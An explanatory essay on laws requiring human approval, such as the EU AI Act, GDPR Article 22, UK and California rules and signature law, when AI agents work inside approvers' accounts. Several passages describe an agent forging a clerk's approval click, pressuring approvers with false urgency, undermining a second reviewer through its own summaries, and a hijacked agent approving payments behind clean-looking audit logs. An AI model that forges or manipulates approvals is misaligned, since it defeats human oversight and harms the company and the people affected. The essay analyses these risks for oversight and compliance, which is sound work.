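# Legal requirements for human approval when AI agents can forge or pressure it

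## What a required human approval is meant to prove

Many laws, and far more internal rules, forbid an action until a person has approved it. Companies require a manager to sign off before they make a large payment. Software teams require a reviewer to approve new code before it goes live. Some statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act, require people to oversee automated systems. When the stakes are high, a rule may require two people to approve (dual authorisation, or the four-eyes rule). The approver is the person whose approval the rule requires. The relying service is the bank, software system or authority that acts because it has received that approval.

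A service that relies on a human approval, such as a bank, rarely sees the person who gives it. The service receives a message and stores a record. From that record the service, and perhaps later an auditor or a court, infers that a person looked at the action and agreed to it. That inference was never certain, since people shared passwords and signed things unread even before AI agents. Agents weaken it further because they work inside the same email accounts, browsers and workflow tools that people use to send approvals. An agent may have produced the approval itself, or a person may have given it in response to a false request or while tired from hours of reviewing similar ones.

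### AI agents and the accounts they use

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts, often with a person's access rights. It is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model receives a list of tools with a description of each and produces a structured call, for example to send an email or query a database. A host program executes the call and returns the result, which the model uses in its next step. The paper cites a count of 177,436 such tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds that agents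 pursue loosely specified goals and are designed to run without continuous human intervention.

An agent needs access to accounts to do useful office work, and the quickest way to provide it is to lend the agent a person's own accounts. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two security specialists published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that a system accepts at login). Others run the agent on their own computer under their own user account. Either way, the agent can impersonate the person, and the service it connects to may struggle to tell them apart. The post recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to its operator. It draws on public comments about *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*,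 a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), so the recommendation reflects what people in the field want more than what most offices do now.

### One payment, from request to execution

Suppose a company pays its suppliers through its bank's online portal, and any payment above €100,000 needs approval from both the finance clerk and the finance manager. The clerk has an AI agent that handles invoices and can read and write in the clerk's email and browser. An invoice for €480,000 arrives, and the agent prepares the payment.

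The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems and email. An attacker takes control of a minor tool connected to the agent, uses the agent's privileges to approve payments, and leaves audit logs that look legitimate.

The €480,000 payment goes through five steps. First, the agent requests it by entering the payee, the account number and the amount. The portal then displays the request in the clerk's browser, the clerk clicks to approve or reject it, and the portal records the decision. The same three steps follow for the manager. Once the record contains two approvals, the bank executes the payment.

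Both the display and the decision depend on what lies between the clerk and the bank. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell et al., 2026), a formal study of approval steps, models three parties: the human, the service, and the platform, which is the computer on which the agent runs. The human has no direct line to the service, so everything the clerk sees and everything the bank receives comes through the platform. *I-HITL* assumes that the agent fully controls this platform. That is pessimistic for most offices today, though an agent that can write in the clerk's browser already has a good part of such control.

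The step from recorded approval to execution can fail without any trickery. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that before agents, the person who approved a change to a program's code typically also held the login that put the change into effect. An agent's process may now hold that login while the reviewer reads the change somewhere else, so the change can go through without the reviewer's approval.

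*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this link on published workflows for n8n, a tool for building automations. Deng and colleagues replayed 59 comparable workflows twice, once with "Approve" and once with "Reject", while intercepting calls to outside services. In four of the 59, the action went ahead after "Reject". Three of these never checked the answer: one sent a customer reply, one queued a video and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch but then wrote the status "Approved". All four would have passed an inspection that only checked whether an approval step existed. Deng and colleagues had picked workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so the rate may not apply to workflows in general.

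Some approvals also remained in effect after their conditions were no longer met. In a banking test, a transfer was approved on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, but the transfer still went through in all four approved runs with each of three models. In the opposite failure, the agent framework CrewAI left 336 of 672 approved actions undone after it paused and resumed its work, although the approvals were still in storage.

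### The four facts

When the bank accepts the clerk's approval, it treats four things as proved: who the approver is (identity), that this person gave the approval (act), what they approved (content), and that they judged it freely and with understanding (judgement).

| Fact | Question about the €480,000 | What must be true for the record to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who approved? | Only the clerk can use the clerk's login |
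| Act | Did the clerk do it? | Only a human hand operates the logged-in browser |
| Content | What did the clerk approve? | The screen displayed the real payee, account and amount, and nobody changed them afterwards |
| Judgement | Did the clerk decide freely and with understanding? | The clerk read the request, could check it and could have refused |

An ordinary approval record contains an account name, a time, a payment number and the word "approved". It is direct evidence only that somebody or something used the clerk's login and triggered the button. Inferring any of the four facts in the table requires the assumption in the right-hand column. Once an agent can write in the clerk's browser, the assumptions behind identity and act no longer hold, even if the agent never misbehaves. The record would be identical whether the clerk or the agent had clicked, so an auditor cannot use it to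 tell which of them did.

Approval records are also weak proof of what a person approved. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that a log entry recording that Alice approved a document doesn't show which version she approved or under which policy. The log often omits the evidence she had in front of her, too.

Some records prove more, but even the best do not prove everything an approval is meant to prove. Under the strict formal definition that Breckenridge and colleagues give, a person has approved a message only if they received a request for that exact message and agreed to it. A system that meets this definition establishes that someone gave approval and what they approved. In their model, the person's identity must be established beforehand, when they enrol a device. The model does not cover whether the person considers the request or approves it without thought. Breckenridge and colleagues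 also assume that the service carries out exactly the approved action, an assumption that failed in some of the workflows Deng and colleagues replayed.

Evidence of judgement has to come from elsewhere. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and planting faulty proposals, with the action blocked in advance, to see whether reviewers notice. These measures describe an approver's habits over many decisions, so they can cast doubt on the clerk's approval of the €480,000 but cannot establish what the clerk was thinking at the time.

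The payment can go wrong in several ways, and different facts are missing in each. If the agent triggers the approval itself, the approval is forged, because the record carries the clerk's name but the clerk did nothing. The act is missing, and so are content and judgement, because someone who did not approve cannot have weighed anything in particular. Identity also fails, though less obviously. The login is the clerk's, so a check on the account succeeds, but no person approved the payment.

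In a mismatched approval, the clerk does click, but the screen shows the supplier's usual bank account while the order sent to the bank contains a different one. The approval still proves that the clerk clicked, but it doesn't prove that they agreed to the payment the bank received, even if they checked the details on the screen carefully.

A pressured approval is harder to detect from outside because it leaves the same record as a careful one. A clerk may see the right payment on the screen and approve it, but it is the sixtieth request of the day, or the agent has given a persuasive but false reason why the invoice cannot wait. The right person did approve the right payment, but their judgement was missing or distorted.

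The finance manager's approval is supposed to catch all of this, but it will do so only if it does not fail for the same reason as the clerk's. If the manager relies on a summary that the same agent wrote, a single cause can defeat both safeguards (a common-cause failure), and the two names on the record are then little better evidence than one.

### Authentication, authorisation, attestation and oversight

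These four terms come up constantly in discussions of approval, and people often run them together.

Authentication is meant to establish who someone is, but in practice it establishes something narrower. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) cover how people log in to US government systems. NIST's *Glossary* for the guidelines defines authentication as proving possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a security key, that belongs to an account. An agent that has the clerk's password can do this, and an agent working in the clerk's browser after login may never have to. The glossary also defines "authentication intent", which requires the user to do something, such as press a button, so that malware cannot log in unnoticed. Of the definitions, this one comes closest to showing that the person acted, but it confirms an intention to log in, not to pay €480,000.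 NIST also acknowledges that authentication can do virtually nothing against users who collude with an attacker.

In everyday speech, a clerk who "authorises" a payment approves it. In computing, authorisation means checking a request against a rule, usually automatically, such as whether an account has the right to approve payments of a given size. Surapani and colleagues insist on the distinction because a request can come with a valid credential and still exceed what anyone delegated. Their example is OAuth, a widely used standard for giving an application access to an account. An ordinary OAuth permission to send email doesn't specify the recipient or the task. In the running example, the portal could confirm that the login is the clerk's and that the clerk may approve large payments, even if no human had approved this one.

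Attestation consists of signed statements, which others can check, about where a key is held and how an approval was produced. Breckenridge and colleagues explain that some security keys and hardware wallets sign the keys they generate, and that a service can trace that signature back to the manufacturer. This shows that the key is inside the device and whether the user can copy it out. Attestation therefore strengthens the evidence of identity and act, but it is evidence about hardware and does not show whether the clerk read the invoice.

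Oversight means that someone is able to judge the action and stop it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines it broadly as at least one natural person supervising an AI system, typically with the authority to influence what it does. On that view, someone who approves every request as a matter of routine provides no oversight, however complete the records are. A company can therefore have sound authentication, correct authorisation and attested devices without anyone overseeing its payments.

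### In the loop and on the loop

The usual term for all such arrangements, "human in the loop", is too broad. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three separate traditions: aviation, where the human must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human responses help to train the model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the person "in the loop" may be setting a goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction or inspecting the result. For example, a manager who approves the plan "pay this month's invoices" has no chance to catch one wrong account number. A request for approval that arrives after the money has irrevocably gone only notifies the manager of the payment.

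Baum and Laux (2026) offer a cleaner, causal test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A human is in the loop, like a gate, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that human's contribution. A mandatory sign-off therefore puts the human in the loop, however routine it has become. A human is on the loop, like a switch, if the process runs by default and the human can step in to prevent or change the outcome. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role differs in kind between the two, whereas an older scale of automation levels puts "the computer acts if the human approves" right next to "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time", as if they differed only slightly.

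Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends on the decision. At the company, the clerk and the manager are in the loop for payments above €100,000. If the agent may pay smaller invoices alone while the manager watches the list of outgoing payments and can stop one before it leaves, the manager is on the loop for those.

If the agent can produce an approval that the bank will accept as the clerk's, the payment no longer needs the clerk, so under the causal test the clerk is not in the loop, whatever the company's manual requires. Pressured approvals have a similar effect. The clerk's click is still necessary, but *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues that where approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than the level stated in the policy.

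Baum and Laux classify the human oversight that the EU AI Act demands as corrective, with the human on the loop. They add that, to meet this requirement, the overseer must be prepared to intervene and able to do so effectively, as well as being in the right causal position.

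## Laws that require a person to oversee or decide

The oversight duty that Baum and Laux analysed is in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It applies only to high-risk AI systems. These are certain systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Paying suppliers is not among those purposes, so Article 14 does not apply to the clerk's approval of the €480,000. Data protection law has little relevance either, because a payment to another company is not a decision about an individual.

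Hiring is different. Suppose the same company uses an AI system to rank job applicants and propose rejections, and a reviewer in the personnel department must click "confirm" before a rejection goes out. Under the AI Act, this company is the system's deployer, and the company that developed the system and put it on the market is its provider.

### What Article 14 demands of a system

The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page of its online AI Act Explorer, reproduces the text as amended up to 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires the system to have a design, including a suitable interface, that lets people oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires the oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy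 and context. The provider builds them in or identifies them for the deployer to put in place.

Paragraph 4 lists what the ranking system must enable its reviewer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The reviewer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any proposed rejection and to stop the system safely.

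Every item on Article 14's list is an ability, so a provider can prove them all with design documents, a manual and a demonstration before anyone has reviewed an application. The automation-bias item is especially easy to meet on paper, because the overseer must be able to remain aware of the bias, but the paragraph doesn't require proof that they resisted it. Article 14 also doesn't define "effectively".

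Article 14's reference to foreseeable misuse may give it more force against AI agents than its drafters expected. Office workers now commonly run agents in their own browsers, so a regulator could argue that a provider should foresee an agent pressing the "confirm" button and should design the button so that an agent cannot press it. The wording of Article 14 neither confirms nor rules out this reading.

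The Act requires human confirmation in one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Paragraph 5 bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

### What the deployer must do and record

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties. Under Article 26(2), they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Companies often treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof that they have done this, according to an article on deployers' evidence gaps from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

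An organization chart is weak evidence that a reviewer has authority. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives the example of the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to set grades in 2020. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. A personnel reviewer could also lack power in practice if their manager questions every rejection they reverse.

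Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, which may require a person to confirm each rejection. Deployers must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. If an agent clicks in the reviewer's place, this duty to report may not apply, because the system is probably no longer being used as instructed. Article 26 has a separate reporting rule that covers the rejections if they amount to a serious incident.

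The logging duties do not generally require evidence of human action. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The logs must identify the people who verified a result only when the system is used for remote biometric identification. The article has no such requirement for the reviewer in a hiring system. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That period may be too short for an applicant who complains late.

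*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reads the article more strictly. It says that typical logs cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, and argues that these do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. It proposes recording each oversight checkpoint and who owned the final decision. The argument from the article's purpose is reasonable, but the text does not list these items, and a provider could fairly reply that the legislature required named reviewers for biometric systems and chose not to for other systems.

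Even if the log named a reviewer, that would be limited evidence that this person did the review, because the log records the account holder's name no matter who clicked. The biometric rule has the same weakness.

Article 26(10) is stricter. Police who use a biometric system to search recorded material for a suspect must request authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, and must document each use in the police file. That authority is outside the deployer's organisation, and an inspector can ask it directly whether it authorised the use.

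### Dates, standards and guidance

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, such as the hiring system, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its preamble, the duties were delayed because technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late.

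A system already on the market or in service when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A company that installs a hiring system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for years without any duty under Article 14 or 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

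Gibson (2026) explains in *Human oversight the real safeguard as AI content rules come into effect* that, since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required organisations to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control. For this exemption to apply, Article 50 of the Act also requires someone to hold editorial responsibility for the text. If an agent marks an article as reviewed but no editor has looked at it, the publisher has no human review to support the exemption.

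For the high-risk duties, much will depend on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European Commission requests from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirement the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight and logging among the subjects for which it has requested standards.

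The European standards on logging and human oversight are still drafts, split from a single document that CEN and CENELEC had planned on logging, transparency and human oversight. The logging draft went out for comment in May 2026. DIN, the German standards body, published the English draft on human oversight on 7 August, with comments open until 7 October 2026. The contents list of the oversight draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes testing for automation bias, overloaded overseers, and the functions for overriding or reversing an output. It has a section on the independence of reviewers, but only for remote biometric identification. Similarly, in the logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the heading on people involved in review appears only under biometric systems. If the final standards keep this structure, a provider of hiring software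 could probably gain the presumption of conformity without recording who reviewed a rejection.

Outsiders have had trouble following this work. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness from the organisations that write the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

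Official guidance is also limited. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission released draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) address only which systems count as high-risk. Guidelines on the requirements themselves, including Articles 14 and 26, are still to come.

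A guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. It is not binding and predates the new dates. For most high-risk uses, it recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, and it advises against review after the fact because harm to people's rights can be hard to undo. This is stricter than Baum and Laux's reading that Article 14 requires only that someone be able to step in. AESIA also advises that the system record both the action it proposed and the action the responsible person finally took, which would show whether the reviewer ever departs from the ranking.

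AESIA's other useful idea is a "forced error" mode, which plants mistakes much as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests. It is limited to test environments because planted errors in live use could cause real ones. The results therefore show what a reviewer can do when tested, but are weak evidence about a particular rejection during busy live work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) places the options on a range from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. Article 14 does not specify how far along that range an authority may insist on going.

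### Decisions based solely on automated processing

In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews interviews Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at Université Grenoble Alpes. Kutterer suggests that companies preparing for Article 14 look to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, for guidance. Article 14 requires human oversight, while Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Whether the GDPR's restriction applies therefore depends on the human contribution to the decision.

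A company may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome. Rejecting a job applicant can fall under the contract exception. The European data protection authorities accept in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need an automated first sift.

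Those guidelines also contain the most influential test of human involvement. Oversight of the decision must be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatic results without any real influence on them, the decision is still solely automated.

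The EDPS reaches a similar position from research on how people behave. When an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is effectively automated, and the EDPS recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it ran autonomously. Its example is a risk-assessment tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017. Officers formally decided whether to send a suspect to a rehabilitation programme, but in practice they often followed the tool. The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" oversight as involvement with a tangible positive effect on outcomes. It states that neither definition is meant as an interpretation of the law, and a court could adopt a weaker standard.

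The EU's Court of Justice widened Article 22 in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the lender would usually be unable to explain the score.

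A person's signature at the end of a process does not always take the process outside Article 22. The legally decisive step may have come earlier, when a machine produced the result that the person followed. If the personnel reviewer almost always confirms an outside firm's ranking, the firm may itself be making automated decisions. However, SCHUFA concerned two organisations, and part of the Court's reasoning depended on their being separate. It is less clear what the judgment adds when one company does both the ranking and the review, a situation the 2018 guidelines already address in large part.

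Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and to clarify that the contract exception can apply even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that this would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among the member states seems to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their joint position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the next step is negotiation with the Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations produce a new law.

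### Britain and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The replacement, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, took effect on 5 February 2026. Under it, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act puts into statute the word "meaningful", which EU authorities had used in guidance, but does not define it. It requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, and it allows the government to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

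Whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision now matters less in Britain than in the EU. British organisations may generally make significant decisions by automated means, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If a company's reviewer contributes nothing, the decision is therefore not necessarily unlawful, but the company breaks the law if it left out these safeguards because it believed a person had decided.

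California's privacy regulations cover businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in significant decisions about hiring, lending, housing, education or healthcare. A process counts as having human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the business must notify people before using the technology, explain its role in a decision on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

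Of all these tests, California's comes closest to establishing whether the reviewer actually exercised judgement. A company can prove competence and authority with a training certificate and a job description, since neither changes from case to case. The reviewer must also analyse the output in each case, but the regulations do not prescribe any particular record of that analysis.

### A decision reserved for clinicians

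Most of these laws let a company forgo a human decision if it accepts further duties, but California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, offers no such option. It governs utilisation review, in which a health insurer checks whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to cover it. An insurer may use AI in this review, but the AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary.

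The statute also requires the clinician to decide by reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. California insurance law already required an insurer that refuses a request to give the treating provider the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. This is better evidence of human review than a log entry, because a treating doctor who doubts that anyone read the file can call that professional and ask about the case.

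### Two bad confirmations

Two cases show how differently these rules work. An agent with access to the reviewer's browser might click "confirm" on a rejection while the reviewer is elsewhere, or the reviewer might click it without reading the application. For Senate Bill 1120, the equivalent is a clinician's confirmation that an insurer should refuse a treatment.

| Rule | An agent clicks "confirm" | The reviewer confirms without reading |
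|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Breach by the deployer if the instructions for use require human confirmation; possible breach by the provider if it should have foreseen the problem | Breach by the deployer if the reviewer lacked training, authority or support; otherwise hard to establish |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, so unlawful without an exception and the required safeguards | The same if it is routine; uncertain for a single lapse |
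| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Solely automated, so unlawful without the safeguards | Probably the same, depending on the meaning of "meaningful" |
| California privacy regulations | No human involvement, so duties of notice and explanation apply | The same, because the reviewer analysed nothing |
| California Senate Bill 1120 | Breach: no clinician made the determination | Breach: the clinician did not review and consider the file |

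The AI Act is the least certain of these laws to cover an agent that clicks the approval itself or a reviewer who confirms without reading. Its duties concern the system's design and the reviewer's qualifications, and a company can meet both even when an agent does the clicking. The unread confirmation is even harder to bring under the Act. If the company trained the reviewer and gave them real authority and enough time, it has done what Article 26(2) requires, and no provision obliges the reviewer to read. But if the reviewer had four hundred applications to clear in an afternoon, an authority could argue that the company withheld the "necessary support".

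Under the European rules, organisations are liable. The AI Act allows fines for breaches by providers and deployers of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). For a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of turnover, and the rejected applicant can also claim compensation. The company that decides why and how to use the applicants' data is liable for both the fine and the compensation. It may have a contractual claim against the agent's supplier, but that does not affect what it owes the applicant. Under Senate Bill 1120, the insurer is responsible to its state regulator.

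In Deutsche Wohnen (C-807/21), also decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that an authority may fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent infringement, but need not show that management knew of it. If a company objected that it never told the agent to click, the outcome would therefore depend on whether the company was negligent. It would struggle to argue that it was not if it had let the agent write in the browser used for confirming rejections, with nothing to stop it from pressing the button.

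All of this depends on somebody finding out. The first case is harder to detect, because the hiring system's log contains the reviewer's name and a plausible time. The evidence that would expose the agent is elsewhere, perhaps in the agent's own activity log or in a calendar showing that the reviewer was on leave. The AI Act leaves a gap here, because it requires the company to keep the hiring system's logs but not those of a general office agent, which is not normally a high-risk system.

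National authorities will supervise most deployers under the AI Act, and deployers must cooperate with them. Under amendments by the European Parliament and Council, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through those authorities, which may request them from the company. The GDPR also requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies. If the company cannot tell from its records whether the reviewer or the agent clicked, it will struggle to show that a person took part in the decision.

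Unread confirmations are easier to detect across many records than in a single one. In 2023 ProPublica reported, citing internal documents from the US health insurer Cigna, that the company's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. The individual refusals had doctors' names on them, and only the totals raised the question of whether anyone had read the files. A regulator with the same kind of data could do the same calculation. In Britain, the 2025 Act also allows the data protection authority to summon people for interview, so it could ask the reviewer what was in the application.

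## When the law treats an electronic approval as a person's own act

Under the GDPR or California's Senate Bill 1120, an agent's click does not become a human decision just because a reviewer's name is on it. Contract and payment law often reach the opposite result, because a supplier or bank needs to know whom a click binds, even when nobody can establish who made it. Rules of attribution determine when a click, code or signature counts as a named person's act. If the act was not that person's, other rules determine who bears the loss.

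Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with thieves and dishonest colleagues in mind. The clerk's own agent is neither, and the outcome often depends on how it gained the ability to approve payments. The clerk may have told it to approve them, or may have given it browser access only to handle invoices, without thinking about what else it could do there. Or the clerk may have done neither, for example because an attacker installed the agent.

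### Sole control in EU signature law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, sets out three levels of electronic signature. The lowest level covers almost any electronic data that a person uses to sign, including a typed name or a click on "approve". An advanced signature must identify the signatory, be uniquely linked to them and reveal any later change to what they signed. The signatory must also be able, "with a high level of confidence", to use the signing data (usually a secret key) under their sole control. A qualified signature is an advanced one made with a certified device and backed by a certificate from a supervised provider. It has the legal effect of a handwritten signature. Courts cannot reject signatures at the lower levels merely because they are electronic, but anyone relying on them usually has more to prove.

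On paper, the sole-control condition is well suited to cases involving AI agents because it isn't limited to misuse by people. If an agent can trigger the clerk's key, the clerk does not have sole control, even if the agent never uses the key.

Certification covers the device and the provider's procedures, but not how the clerk works. If the clerk kept the PIN in a file that the agent could read, the agent could sign with it. The certificate would stay valid, and a bank that checked the signature would find nothing wrong. It is also unclear whether such a signature still counts as advanced. The text refers to what the signatory *can* do, so a bank could argue that the clerk was able to keep sole control and chose not to. The clerk could reply that control was shared when the agent signed.

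eIDAS leaves the consequences largely to national law. In Germany, a qualified signature that passes verification counts as the holder's own unless the holder produces facts that raise serious doubt. An activity log that places the agent in the browser at that minute might be enough. Without one, the clerk has little more than a denial.

Only a natural person can be a signatory under eIDAS. Companies use electronic seals, which show that a document came from the company but not that a human approved it. An agent could produce approvals under a seal without forging anything, but they would not satisfy a rule that requires a person. The click approving the €480,000 is at most a signature of the lowest level, so the law does not require sole control for it.

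### The agent as its user's tool

American contract law has long dealt with software agents. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws issued the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a model law, in 1999. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer, reports that every state except New York has adopted it. Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person". Any kind of proof is allowed, including evidence of how well a security procedure works.

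A person's acts include those of their "electronic agent", a program that initiates actions or responds without an individual's review. The drafters' official comments give the example of a computer programmed to reorder goods when stock reaches a set level. The purchase order it issues is its owner's act, as if the owner had typed it. The drafters reason that a tool has no will, so whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. Section 14 adds that two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. The necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

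If a clerk has authority to buy for the company and sets an agent to accept offers up to a limit, the resulting contracts bind the company. The outcome is less clear when the agent does something nobody set it to do. The drafters assumed that programs stay within their preset instructions, but they foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts to adapt the definition.

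A court could rule either way if the clerk carelessly gave the agent access. The drafters' reasoning about tools suggests that users answer for whatever their agents do, but their examples point to a narrower rule, since each involves an act that the person performed, authorised or programmed. A supplier who dealt in good faith would probably have the better case, because the clerk chose the agent and the supplier could not see its instructions.

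If the clerk did neither, the company can bring evidence of forgery. The Act is dated on this point. Its drafters expected a good security procedure to help defeat a false claim that "a hacker intervened", but strong security makes an outside hacker less likely without reducing the chance that an agent in the clerk's browser was responsible.

The Act's rule on mistakes doesn't help either, because it covers only human errors. An individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's program can cancel the transaction if the program offered no chance to correct it, provided they give prompt notice, return what they received and have not benefited from it. If the company's own agent orders 1,000 parts instead of 100, the ordinary law of mistake applies. The drafters suggest a confirmation screen as a safeguard, but an agent can click through that too.

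None of this makes an agent's click count as the human approval that another law requires. The Act leaves those requirements in place. For example, a notary may sign electronically, but the drafters note that the notary must still be in the room with the signer and check who they are. An agent's click could therefore bind the company to a supplier and also breach a rule requiring a person to approve the purchase.

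### A signature that takes two people to misuse

One older US rule, *Electronic signature components and controls* (section 11.200 of Title 21 of the federal regulations), directly addresses misuse. It applies to drug makers and other companies that keep electronic records for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A signature that does not use biometrics must have at least two components, such as a user name and a password, and only its genuine owner may use it. The company must also ensure that any attempt by someone else to use it "requires collaboration of two or more individuals".

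Suppose a quality manager at a drug factory must sign before a batch leaves the plant. A colleague who wants to sign in the manager's name should need help from someone else, such as the manager, who could reveal the password, or an administrator, who could reset it. That person may refuse or report the attempt.

If the manager's browser stores the password, an agent working there can sign as the manager with one person's unwitting help, or with no one's. On a literal reading, the company has then broken the rule, because its system did not ensure that misuse would require two people. The company might reply that "anyone other than its genuine owner" refers only to people, so the clause doesn't cover software. It would still have to explain how the owner alone used the signature. It would also have to reconcile the agent's signing with the eCFR's *General requirements*, which make each signature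 unique to one individual and forbid its reuse by anyone else.

The company's better argument would come from contract law, where it could say that the manager signed using the agent as a tool. That is plausible if the manager told the agent which batch to sign. It is much weaker if the agent decided what to sign, and weaker still if the manager only carelessly left the agent with access.

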